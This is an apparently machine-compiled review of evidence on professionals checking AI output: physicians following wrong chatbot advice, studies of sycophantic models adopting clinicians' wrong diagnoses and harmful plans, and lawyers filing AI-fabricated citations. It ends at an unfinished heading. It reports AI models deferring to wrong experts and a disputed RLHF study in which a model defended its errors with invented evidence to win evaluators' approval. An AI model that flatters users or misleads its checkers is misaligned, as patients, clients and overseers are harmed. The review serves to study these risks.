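Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used errors that a model made itself. They built CORA, an assistant that searches medical texts and cites its sources, and tested it on 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw CORA's answers and citations and could revise their own answers. Across 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 of their wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

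When physicians started with the right answer and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer 64.6% of the time. But this leaves out the questions that both got wrong. The counts in the paper allow a fuller calculation:

| CORA's answer | Decisions | Physician right before seeing it | Physician right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 473 (73%) | 577 (90%) |
| Wrong | 92 | 48 (52%) | 31 (34%) |

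Physicians ended up with the right answer on only a third of the questions that CORA got wrong. Those questions were also harder for the physicians, who initially answered 52% of them correctly, compared with 73% of the rest.

When physicians thought none of CORA's citations supported its wrong answer, they kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 decisions, compared with 8 of 23 when at least one citation seemed supportive. The citations may not have caused all of this gap, since physicians whom CORA had already persuaded may have judged its sources more favorably. The numbers are also small. Still, a doctor who checks a chatbot by glancing at its references may become more confident in a wrong answer.

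A Spanish experiment distinguished doctors following an AI's mistake from doctors making the same mistake on their own. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients on deliberately difficult cases. An AI assistant listened to every consultation but displayed its suggestions in only some of them. When its leading suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% if they couldn't. The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.09). One of the study's three listed affiliations is the company that makes the assistant.

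The 38.8% may matter more than the difference, because these doctors often made the same mistake as the AI even though they could not have been following it. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) points to a similar overlap in breast screening, where the abnormalities that radiologists find hard to diagnose are also hard for AI. A doctor can fail to catch an error because the case is hard, without any automation bias.

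### Does good advice make up for the bad?

Supporters of these tools can reasonably point out that the tools also correct doctors' mistakes. CORA was wrong in about one decision in eight, and its good advice fixed far more mistakes than its bad advice caused. If physicians kept responding to right and wrong answers as they did in this experiment, CORA would have to be wrong nearly half the time to lower their overall accuracy. The Spanish doctors also did better overall with their assistant, including the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations when they could see its suggestions and 62.3% when they could not. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues in which clinicians using LLMs had better average performance on several diagnostic measures, although the results varied widely and many of the studies had a substantial risk of bias.

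These results are a good reason for a hospital to consider an accurate tool. They are weaker evidence that doctors can catch a chatbot's mistakes, because most of the gain comes from cases in which the tool was right. An average also ignores severity, so a missed cancer counts the same as a missed rash.

### Would doctors check more carefully in real life?

Doctors might be more careful when a mistake could hurt a real patient than when they diagnose a written case, but they also have less time to think in a real clinic. In an editorial on the study by Jabbour and colleagues, Rohan Khera of Yale University and colleagues argued that time pressure would probably make automation bias worse. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on tissue samples, partly supports this. Wrong AI advice overturned an expert's correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, with or without time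 pressure, but the resulting errors were larger when experts had to hurry. The 560 assessments include those in which the AI was right, so the 7% is not the share of wrong AI answers that experts failed to catch.

Evidence from real clinics shows that doctors can also trust AI too little. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, an LLM reviewed clinicians' documentation and issued a red alert when it classed something as incorrect or harmful. Experts rated 92% of 1,000 outputs as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these encounters, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered 71.6% of the clinicians' decisions unjustified. Telling doctors to be more sceptical would therefore risk making them ignore more good advice.

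Another real-world trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without the chatbot's help and found no systematic difference. This is good evidence that the doctors weren't simply copying the chatbot's output, but it does not show how many of its errors they noticed.

Real practice also lets doctors see what happens to their patients, which could teach them to distrust a bad tool. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two online experiments with 223 physicians in total. Each physician decided whether to give an unproven drug to each of 60 fictitious patients, and learned immediately whether that patient recovered. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. In fact, the labels made no difference to anyone's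 chance of recovery.

In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The 105 physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others, then rated its effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating for both groups was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates, but their ratings averaged 69.5 for the highly sensitive group and 51 for the other. In the second experiment, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was zero, but the 118 physicians' ratings averaged 67.6 for the highly sensitive group and 47.2 for the other.

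The physicians' own choices probably helped hide the error. Because they gave the drug to fewer of the "less sensitive" patients, they saw fewer recoveries after treatment in that group, which made the label seem right. A doctor who withholds a treatment on a chatbot's advice has the same problem, because the patients who would have shown that the advice was wrong never get the treatment.

The difference in ratings between the two groups of patients in the second experiment suggests that the AI labels affected the ratings. But the labels can't explain everything, because people often overrate a useless treatment when most patients get better anyway, and there was no group without labels for comparison. Vinas and colleagues recruited participants through an online survey platform, relied on them to report their profession truthfully and told them nothing about how well the AI worked. The physicians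 also had no medical history to consult, so they had much less information to weigh against the AI's label than they would in a clinic.

### Errors that agree with the doctor

None of these experiments tested sycophantic errors. Qazi and colleagues planted errors in advance, regardless of what each physician might suspect. Vinas and colleagues also used fixed labels, and CORA answered without seeing the physician's answer. The experiment with the Spanish assistant came closest, because the assistant's only input was the conversation the doctor led. A doctor who suspected heart disease and asked only about the heart would have given it mostly evidence about the heart. Cusacovich and colleagues did not measure whether this happened.

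Sycophantic errors may be harder to catch because there is no disagreement to prompt a second look. When CORA contradicted a physician who was right, the physician had a reason to reconsider, and still ended with the right answer about two-thirds of the time. A sycophantic assistant would agree with a physician who was wrong. The closest equivalent in the CORA experiment is the 44 decisions in which the physician and CORA both started with a wrong answer, though not necessarily the same one. The physician did not reach the right answer in any of them.

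## What happens when the chatbot agrees with the person checking it?

A chatbot that gives way to a mistaken professional no longer provides a second check, and its agreement may discourage the professional from looking again. Models differ greatly in how often they give way. In recent medical tests, some abandoned a correct diagnosis nearly every time a simulated doctor argued against it, while others rarely did.

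### The arithmetic of a second check

The chance that two checkers both miss an error is the chance that the first misses it, multiplied by the chance that the second misses it given that the first already has:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses | first missed)

The second checker's ordinary miss rate can stand in for the last term only if the two checks are independent.

Suppose a doctor sees 1,000 patients and misjudges 100 of them. An assistant that assesses each case without seeing the doctor's opinion contradicts 80 of those errors, and the doctor accepts every correction. That leaves 20 misjudged patients, or 2%. Now suppose the assistant sees the doctor's opinion first and, as a result, agrees with the doctor in half of those 80 cases. Only 40 errors are corrected, which leaves 60 misjudged patients, or 6%. The number of misjudged patients has tripled, but a test that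 left out the doctor's opinion would give the assistant the same score in both cases.

The deferential assistant's agreement is also weaker evidence that the doctor is right, though it looks the same on the screen. This example assumes for simplicity that neither assistant objects when the doctor is right. The independent assistant then agrees with the doctor in 920 cases, and the doctor is wrong in 20 of them, or 1 in 46. The deferential assistant agrees in 960 cases, and the doctor is wrong in 60 of them, or 1 in 16.

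Doctors also catch some of their own mistakes, because a lingering doubt leads them to order another test or call a colleague. Suppose the doctor would normally catch 30% of the remaining errors this way, but only 10% after the assistant has agreed:

| Assistant | Errors left at first | Left if the doctor later catches 30% | Left if agreement cuts this to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 70 | Does not apply |
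| Independent | 20 | 14 | 18 |
| Gives way in half of the 80 cases | 60 | 42 | 54 |
| Gives way in all 80 cases | 100 | 70 | 90 |

A doctor using the half-deferential assistant leaves 54 errors, compared with 70 for an unaided doctor. A doctor using the fully deferential one leaves 90, and so would do better without it. With these numbers, the assistant does net harm once it gives way in more than about 72% of the cases where it should have objected.

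Real doctors don't accept every correction. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* notes that they often dismiss accurate suggestions in favour of their first impressions and accept wrong ones that fit what they already thought. When the medical assistant CORA was right and the physician was wrong, the physician switched to the right answer 64% of the time. At that rate, the independent assistant would leave about 49 errors before any second thoughts, and the half-deferential one about 74. Deference would still leave 25 more patients with a wrong diagnosis, compared with 40 if the doctor accepted every correction.

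Deference comes on top of the errors that doctors and AI already share because a case is hard for both.

### How a doctor's notes change the model's own analysis

The most detailed measurements come from Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*. They used 61 published case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine* to test eight models at 21 settings, which differed mainly in how much the model reasoned before answering. Each model first listed possible diagnoses and next steps from the case description alone. It then received the same description with a clinician's list and plan, and was told to do its own analysis.

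In the expert version, the clinician's list included the correct diagnosis and the plan was appropriate. In the misleading version, the list left out the correct diagnosis, and the plan included steps that an inexperienced clinician might suggest but that could harm the patient. The researchers ran each case 20 times under each condition.

After models read the clinician's notes, their answers overlapped much more with the clinician's. The share of runs in which the model and the clinician listed at least three of the same diagnoses rose from 65.8% to 93.5%. For next steps, it rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. A good model and a good doctor will think of many of the same diseases anyway, so the rise matters more than the final figure. The size of the rise also varied widely between models. The proportion of the clinician's diagnoses that appeared in the model's list rose by 10.6 percentage points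 for Gemini 3 Pro at its low reasoning setting, and by 48.5 points for a version of Qwen3 that answers without extended reasoning.

The researchers found a similar pattern using material from a trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in which 70 clinicians worked with an AI system built for joint diagnosis. In these runs, the share with at least three diagnoses in common rose from 8.3% to 79.4%. But the researchers used GPT-4o for this part, which was among the most easily influenced models in the main experiment.

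Lopez and colleagues use the term "content steering" for when a model incorporates a clinician's suggestions into what it presents as its separate analysis, beyond what it would have produced alone. Steering can help or harm, depending on whether the clinician is right.

In a hypothetical case, a doctor sees a breathless woman who has just come home on a long flight, and he suspects pneumonia. He types her symptoms and his own list of diagnoses (pneumonia, bronchitis, asthma) into a chatbot and asks for an independent assessment. The chatbot ranks pneumonia first, explains why, and adds heart failure at the bottom. It leaves out a blood clot in the lung, which it would have listed if the doctor had given it only the symptoms.

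That reply doesn't read like flattery. When a chatbot writes "you're right, I apologise", the doctor can see that it has changed its answer. Here he has no earlier answer to compare, and the reasoning looks like the model's own. He could detect the steering only by asking again without his list, which few people would do after getting a sensible answer. A lawyer's theory of a case could steer a memo in the same way, although these measurements cover only medicine.

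### What steering does to accuracy

Misleading notes made the models less likely to list the correct diagnosis. Across the 21 settings, the share of runs that included it fell by an average of 5.4 percentage points compared with the model working alone, and the fall was statistically significant in 14 settings. The share fell by 29.8 points for GPT-4o and 17.2 for Llama 3.3 70B, but barely changed for Gemini 3 Pro at either setting.

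Expert notes raised the same measure by an average of 20.4 points, with gains of 9.2 to 44.2 points across all 21 settings. Taken at face value, these averages favour sharing notes, since the gains outweigh the losses if a clinician's list contains the right diagnosis more than about 21% of the time.

But part of that gain comes from copying. The expert's list already contained the correct diagnosis, so a model could improve its score by repeating the list. Lopez and colleagues say they cannot easily separate this from better reasoning. A doctor who has already thought of the right disease gains little from reading it again. The model's ranking may still help a doctor choose among several candidates, because expert notes also made all 21 settings more likely to put the correct diagnosis first.

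A safety check matters most when the doctor has missed the diagnosis, and models given misleading notes still did fairly well in those cases. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5 listed the correct diagnosis in 75.5% of runs when it worked alone and in 65.1% when it was given misleading notes. The notes therefore made it less useful as a check, but it still supplied the missing diagnosis in most runs. These results may overstate the models' ability, because the cases were published and some could have been in the training data.

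### Harmful next steps

A misleading plan can do damage even if the list of diagnoses still includes the right one. Clinicians rated each harmful step in the misleading plans by the worst harm it might cause, from mild harm to death. The next table gives the percentage of these steps that a model repeated at least once in 20 runs.

| Possible harm | Average of 21 settings | GPT-4o | GPT-5, high reasoning | Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning |
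|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 58.4% | 89.8% | 59.3% | 39.0% |
| Moderate | 54.6% | 87.9% | 48.5% | 34.3% |
| Severe | 41.0% | 90.2% | 37.7% | 31.1% |
| Death | 32.1% | 77.8% | 25.9% | 11.1% |

In 14 of the 21 settings, the models repeated fewer steps at each higher level of harm. This is encouraging, but even the lowest figure in the bottom row is above zero.

These percentages are higher than the risk in a single conversation, because a step counts even if it appeared in only one run out of 20. They also include steps that a model would sometimes have suggested without any prompting. When Lopez and colleagues subtracted each model's unprompted overlap with the harmful steps, the increase from misleading notes was 34.2 percentage points for GPT-4o and at most about half a point for Gemini 3 Pro. The most dangerous category apparently contained only 27 different steps, since its percentages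 are all multiples of 1/27.

### When the doctor argues back

A doctor's notes put less pressure on a model than a doctor's direct disagreement. To test this, Lopez and colleagues had each model choose a diagnosis, then presented a clinician's argument for a different one. The clinician argued for the correct diagnosis when the model had been wrong, and for a plausible alternative when it had been right. Both arguments in the table included supporting reasons from the case.

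| Model | Accepted a correct argument | Gave way to a wrong argument |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 97.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3 80B, without extended reasoning | 93.5% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3 80B, with extended reasoning | 11.9% | 6.6% |
| GPT-5, without reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 26.3–27.5% | 5.6–7.3% |

The ratio between the columns shows how much a doctor can learn when a model changes its answer. GPT-4o switched to agree with a wrong doctor almost as often as with a right one, so its agreement was almost no evidence that the doctor was correct. GPT-5 with reasoning was roughly four times as likely to accept a correct argument as a wrong one. It rejected most correct arguments, but when it did change its answer, that was some evidence that the doctor was right.

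More reasoning therefore made GPT-5 more independent as a check but less responsive to the doctor's input. A hospital that wants a second opinion should probably accept that, since the doctor makes the final decision and can overrule the model. A doctor who wants to work through a case with the model may find this frustrating.

These results also help calibrate the example of the 100 misjudged patients. If the doctor only shares notes, an average loss of 5.4 points would cut the assistant's 80 objections to about 75 and leave 25 errors. If the doctor argues, an assistant that gives way as often as GPT-4o would leave about 98 errors. Claude Opus 4.5, which gave way to wrong arguments about 43% of the time with extended reasoning, would leave about 54, and GPT-5 with reasoning would leave about 25. These figures are rough, because listing a diagnosis is not the same as objecting to the doctor's.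 Still, the assumption that the assistant gives way half the time seems too pessimistic for a doctor who shares notes with a recent model, but about right for some of the same models when the doctor argues.

Models also resisted weak alternatives better than plausible ones in 20 of the 21 settings, though GPT-4o still accepted 78.5% of the poorest, which no expert would have considered. Supporting reasons usually made an argument more persuasive, but they had the opposite effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. It gave way 42.9% of the time when the clinician gave reasons and 73.9% when the clinician simply asserted the diagnosis, as a busy doctor is quite likely to do. Lopez and colleagues suggest that it may scrutinise reasons but treat a bare assertion as an authoritative judgement, though their experiment couldn't confirm this.

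There is some evidence of the same problem outside medicine. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, Jittham (2026) asked six older models whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, then contradicted every verdict. Accuracy fell for all six, by an average of 6.3 points. The size of the effect is uncertain, because Jittham's counts of answers that changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right imply a fall of about 13 points. Asking only "Are you sure?" changed between 4% and 11% of answers.

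### "I am a medical expert"

Models can respond to a professional's authority as well as to the content of an argument. In *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs*, Christophe, Abdul and colleagues (2026) tested this with multiple-choice medical questions. After recording a model's normal answer, they asked the question again with the line "I think the correct answer is x", where x was wrong. In another version, the user first claimed to be a medical expert.

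Their sycophancy score measures how often a model switches to the user's wrong answer on questions it originally got right. Some models change their answers whenever the wording changes, which would look like sycophancy in a simple count. The researchers therefore estimated how much of the switching was random, based on how often the model switched to a wrong answer the user had not suggested, and subtracted that amount. A score of 0.27 means the model adopted the user's mistake in about 27% of cases after this correction.

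Several models lost more than twice as much accuracy when a wrong suggestion came from an apparent expert rather than an ordinary user. DeepSeek V3.1's accuracy fell by 4.2 percentage points with the ordinary user and 19.8 with the apparent expert. The loss rose from 2.4 to 10.9 points for Kimi K2 and from 7.5 to 19.3 for Mistral Large 3. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120b lost only 1.6 points even with the apparent expert.

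The result for GPT-5.2 is less clear. Christophe and colleagues write that its score stayed at or below 0.05 under expert pressure, but their table gives 0.17 and an 11.2-point fall in accuracy. The 0.17 is probably correct, because the table's two figures are consistent with each other and similar to those for Kimi K2. GPT-4o lost only 4.4 points in this test, but it was among the most pliable models in the experiments by Lopez and colleagues. A model that resists pressure on an exam question may still give in when discussing a case, so a hospital can't rely on a single sycophancy score.

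Christophe and colleagues also conclude that reasoning before answering can make models more vulnerable to experts, because their reasoning can end up justifying the expert's answer. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the results for GPT-5 and Qwen3 above, and with their own detailed table, which lists identical scores for the relevant Qwen3 models with and without the claim of expertise.

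The most useful finding may be how easily the effect weakened. The researchers moved the user's role into the system prompt, the background instructions that a developer writes, and told the model there that it was assisting a medical expert. The user's wrong suggestion remained, but the reasoning models showed almost no loss and the leading models resisted it much better. A hospital could apply this by putting the doctor's role in the system prompt, but it couldn't stop doctors from mentioning their specialty in the chat.

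### Does agreement make professionals more confident?

A deferential assistant does worse than no assistant only if its agreement also reassures the doctor. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, a 2026 study of dental and jaw imaging, describes how a clinician's mistaken assumption could shape the model's answer, which is confident and so seems to confirm the assumption. Seugling (2026), in *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up*, an issue of a newsletter for clinicians, reports a similar argument from a late-2026 paper in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, that a clinician's reasoning errors and a chatbot's add up instead of cancelling out.

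There is good evidence for each half of this loop. Lopez and colleagues showed that clinicians' mistakes change models' answers, and the trial of AI-trained physicians in Pakistan showed that physicians are influenced in turn when a model is wrong. But none of these experiments followed an error from doctor to model and back, so the size of the combined effect is unknown.

The closest evidence on confidence comes from people without specialist knowledge. In one of the two experiments in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), participants received long answers from a 2023 version of GPT-4 and could check the claims online. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. After their research, they were more confident in its answers, even when those answers were wrong. Confidence also rose among the half who received guidance from the model on how to check its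 claims.

So a check can leave people more confident in an error than before. Doctors know more than these participants did and may be harder to reassure. But the participants were checking someone else's answer, and a doctor has an additional reason to believe a diagnosis when it is their own and the model agrees with it.

In the other experiment by Recchia and colleagues, some participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before discussing the question with it. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall. The method might still help when a chatbot agrees with the person checking it, because the model has to present a case against the answer it favours.

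### Can training produce errors that checkers miss?

The dependence described so far arises within a conversation, but it could also begin in training. If the people whose ratings guide RLHF catch obvious errors but miss subtle ones, training will tend to remove the obvious errors and leave the subtle ones.

A lower catch rate need not mean that more errors get past the checkers. Suppose a model makes 50 obvious errors, of which checkers catch 40, and 50 subtle ones, of which they catch 10. If training removes 40 of the obvious errors, the checkers will catch about 18 of the 60 that remain. Their catch rate falls from 50% to 30%, but they miss 42 errors instead of 50. The danger is that training might also reward the model for making its wrong answers more convincing.

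*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that people approved more of a model's wrong answers after RLHF, although the training did not make it better at either of its two tasks. The model answered questions about texts and wrote computer programs, and people had between three and ten minutes to judge whether its answers were correct. Their false positive rate, the share of wrong answers they approved, rose by 24.1% on the questions and 18.3% on the programs. On the questions, the trained model defended its mistakes with selective or invented evidence and with arguments that were consistent but untrue.

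This would be a serious problem for professional oversight, because doctors and lawyers would be checking for errors that training had favored because people like them miss them. But the result has not held up well. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in the code that made the training setup unrealistic and easy for the model to exploit. When they corrected the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims.

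The critics acknowledge that their retest was not comprehensive, so they have not shown that the effect never occurs. *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* also points out that standard RLHF uses feedback from paid annotators, which differs in important ways from feedback from users. Annotators may have more time to check and less interest in being told that they are right. For now, the 2024 experiment supports little more than a plausible concern about training. These bugs don't affect the separate evidence that RLHF can reward agreement with a user's mistaken beliefs.

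### How much independence can a hospital restore?

The simplest way to keep an assistant independent is to ask for its opinion before giving it the doctor's. When that isn't practical, Lopez and colleagues found that changes that take fairly little effort can remove much of the harmful steering.

One safeguard is to run the same question many times and keep only the recommendations that appear in more than half of the answers. With 20 runs, the average share of repeated steps that could cause death fell from 32.1% to 5.3%, and that of repeated steps that could cause severe harm fell from 41.0% to 9.7%. In 10 of the 21 settings, no potentially fatal steps remained after filtering. However, the filter also removed about a fifth of the expert's helpful recommendations.

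The reductions look larger than they would in ordinary use, because the starting figures count any step that appeared even once in 20 runs, while a doctor normally sees only one answer. Voting also works only against suggestions that vary from run to run. All 20 runs read the same misleading notes, so they aren't independent and can all make the same mistake. For GPT-4o, 29.6% of the potentially fatal steps still appeared in a majority of runs.

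The second change is to tell the model that the clinician may be wrong. The researchers tested three approaches on GPT-5 without extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. They added a statement of doubt to the clinician's message ("I am not confident in my reasoning..."), described the user as an inexperienced clinician in the background instructions, or did both. GPT-5 had listed the correct diagnosis 10.4 percentage points less often after misleading notes, and all three approaches closed that gap as well as Gemini's smaller one. With a statement of doubt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 listed the correct diagnosis in 73.0% of runs after misleading notes, slightly more than the 70.5% when it worked alone.

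A doctor who is confidently wrong won't volunteer any doubt, even though that is when it would be most useful to the model. But the software could add a statement of doubt to every message, because the models kept nearly all the benefit of expert notes when the experts also sounded unsure. The models that lost the most to misleading notes also gained the most from the added doubt.

Adding doubt worked less well on the most dangerous recommendations. Averaged across the three models, it cut the share of moderately harmful steps that appeared in most runs from 24.2% to 1.2%, but the share of potentially fatal steps fell only from 3.7% to 2.9%. Without added doubt, GPT-5 repeated 40.7% of the potentially fatal steps at least once. With it, the figure ranged from 37.0% to 51.9%, and one of the three approaches raised it above the original level.

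## What do court filings and insurance reviews show about checking in practice?

Courts hold the best public record of professionals failing to check AI output. In most US courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that its legal arguments have a basis in law and that someone made a reasonable inquiry. A fabricated citation, meaning a model's reference to a source or court decision that does not exist, shows that the check failed. But court records don't show how many filings lawyers checked properly, and they capture invented cases much better than bad advice that agrees with the user.

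### Counting the failures

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains the AI Hallucination Cases database. It lists decisions in which a court or tribunal found, explicitly or by implication, that someone had relied on hallucinated material, and it excludes decisions that mention AI only in passing. Most entries involve fake cases, but false quotations and misdescribed rulings count too. Charlotin includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed that AI was involved, which he describes as a judgement call. For many entries, the only outcome recorded is a warning.

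The database had 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the legal data company Vaquill (2026), which downloaded and counted the entries. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the total had reached 2,334 by late November.

People representing themselves account for 885 of the US entries in Vaquill's count, or 59%. These cases provide little evidence about professional checking because no lawyer was there to review the chatbot's output. The 587 entries involving lawyers are more informative, with 4 in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October. The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate collection of confirmed, suspected and disputed incidents in Britain. His *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) provisionally attributes 64% of its 100 entries to people without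 lawyers and 18% to lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear.

None of this gives an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI. US lawyer entries rose about fifteenfold between 2024 and 2025, but if AI-assisted filings rose more than that, lawyers may have become more careful. Judges and opponents also started looking harder for fakes, which would raise the count by itself. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) points out that the public sees only the cases in which somebody got caught and the court reported it.

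Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, examined 114 US cases involving lawyers and found that 90% of the firms were solo practices or had 25 or fewer lawyers. She suggests that busy caseloads and limited support make checking harder at these firms, which is plausible. But small firms also make up much of the profession, and their share of AI-assisted filings is unknown, so the 90% figure doesn't show that their lawyers are more careless.

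The number of cases has recently been falling. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by 23 November. The latest figures may still rise as Charlotin finds more decisions. He largely credits better models and tools for the fall, and he doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered. But *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a test of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of hallucinated citations did not consistently decline, and GPT-5.1 did worse than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. Better models may therefore explain part of the fall, but it is too early to credit them with all of it.

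Early versions of specialist software did not solve the problem either. Magesh and colleagues (2025) tested research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which search legal documents before answering, and found that they hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. These products have since changed, so the range is now mostly of historical interest, but it explains why a lawyer who had bought a professional tool could still file fake law. Vaquill found a product sold to lawyers in about 30 to 40 of the 117 US lawyer entries that name a tool.

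### When the second signature adds nothing

In American litigation, a lawyer from another state can usually appear in a court only alongside local counsel, a member of that court's bar who shares responsibility for the filings. This provides a second check, because local counsel should notice if the visiting lawyer has trusted a chatbot too much.

In a Delaware federal case, the court discovered that a 2025 brief cited authorities that AI had invented. Local counsel told the magistrate judge that he had received the brief at the last minute, but he took responsibility for its errors. In November 2026 the judge found that all three lawyers involved had broken the rules of professional conduct, and issued $3,000 sanctions against the other two, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The local lawyer had the authority to refuse to file the brief,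 but by his own account he didn't have time to read it properly.

Other courts have been less forgiving. In a Mississippi case, Withers v. Aberdeen, lawyers on both sides cited fabricated cases in their filings. The legal commentator David Lat reports that the local lawyers had signed the filings without reviewing them, and that the judge disqualified them and fined them $1,000 each. In Pennsylvania, Kearney (2026) notes in *Lifetime Well LLC v. Ibspot.com Inc* that members of the local bar swear to ensure that out-of-town colleagues comply with the court's rules. At least eight false citations still reached him. According to the ruling, quoted in Mealey's *Lawyer Hit With $4,000 Sanction For AI's Fake Cites* (2026), they came from one of the "most premier and frequently utilized legal research tools".

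Having more lawyers sign a filing may add no protection if each assumes that another has checked it. In the patent case Lexos v. Overstock, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas (2026) found that five lawyers violated the rules by signing filings that contained fabricated and misrepresented legal authority.

The orders show how checks by local counsel fail, but not how often, because a local lawyer who spots a fake case before filing deletes it and the court never hears about it.

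### The lawyer who removed the quotation marks

*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes Leiske v. Kidd, a dispute over legal fees in Delaware's Court of Chancery. One lawyer in the case should have been unusually well prepared, because he chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading its trial of Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool. He used the tool to help draft and condense arguments, and left citation checking to a junior lawyer and a paralegal.

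The order in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026), by Vice Chancellor Lori Will, sets out what followed:

1. On 22 January 2026 the plaintiffs filed the brief.
2. On 27 January the defendants replied that it contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions.
3. On 28 January the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted that he had used AI to revise the text and had not verified the citations. He attributed the oversight to the paralegal's review. He also filed a corrected brief, which removed the quotation marks around the false statements of law but kept the statements.
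4. The defendants wrote to the court again, listing the misrepresentations that remained and similar problems in another of the plaintiffs' briefs.
5. On 29 January the lawyer replied that the authorities were real and supported his arguments. He complained that the defendants should have raised the errors with him before going to the court.
6. On 1 July Will ordered him and his firm to show why the court should not sanction them.

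One of the surviving statements was that Delaware courts recognise that fiduciaries, such as company directors, "almost always have personal financial stakes" aligned with the companies they serve. The brief cited a real 2002 decision for this, but Will found that the idea did not appear in that decision, which concerned someone's use of corporate funds for personal benefit.

Removing the quotation marks made the error harder to find. Anyone can search a decision for a quoted sentence and see that it isn't there, but to check a paraphrase, a reader has to understand the decision and judge whether it supports the point.

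The firm and the lawyer apologised in July. Will's order that month said a lawyer could not meet the duty to verify by relying on a paralegal, "much less on an artificial intelligence program". In November she ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 and did not penalise the firm, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (2026).

The case shows that knowing about AI is no substitute for reading the sources, and that a second look can fail even after someone has pointed out the error. Lawyers in Couvrette v. Wisnovsky, an Oregon case about a family winery, made a similarly inadequate correction. They deleted fake cases but kept the statements of law that the cases had supposedly supported. Vaquill reports that the court called this a coverup.

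In the North Carolina case *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the court found that a federal prosecutor had knowingly submitted an AI-drafted brief with fabricated quotations and misstated rulings. According to Brinsa, he had at first blamed the errors on filing a draft by mistake, without mentioning AI.

Other lawyers do find their own mistakes. The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware declined to sanction a lawyer who found AI errors in his filing after submitting it, without an opponent's help, and quickly disclosed them.

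### The optimist's case for courts

An optimist could read Leiske v. Kidd as a success for checking. The plaintiffs won the underlying point in February, but the other side had found the false authorities within five days and then caught the inadequate correction. Safety engineers accept that individual layers of protection fail, and here the next layer worked.

According to *An Overview of GenAI Issues in the Courtroom*, the opposing lawyer or the court typically discovers a nonexistent citation by looking it up. Opposing lawyers have a strong motive to check, the skill to understand what they find, and a judge to report it to. Few people who use AI advice outside litigation have anyone like that checking it.

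When lawyers sign a brief without checking its citations, the opponent has to check them, and someone has to pay for that work. In one case involving a winery, NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) counts 15 fake citations and eight fabricated quotations in three briefs filed over five months. The court found that the lawyers had not tried to verify them with a conventional citation checker. One of their clients may have helped generate the fakes with an AI tool, so the lawyers may have been the first professionals to see the client's AI research and may have filed it without catching the fakes.

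The resulting penalties and fee awards totaled $110,204.38, the largest amount Vaquill found for a US case involving lawyers. The Volokh Conspiracy's *$14K Sanction for Local Counsel's Not Meaningfully Supervising Out-of-Jurisdiction Counsel* (2026) reports that the judge ordered local counsel to pay $14,205.66. Such an award can reimburse the other side, but the court can't recover the time it spent.

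The arrangement also depends on the opponent being more careful. In the Mississippi case, both sides had filed fabricated legal authority. *Commit or Abstain?* notes that the documented cases now include judges' own orders.

### Doctors who signed denials in batches

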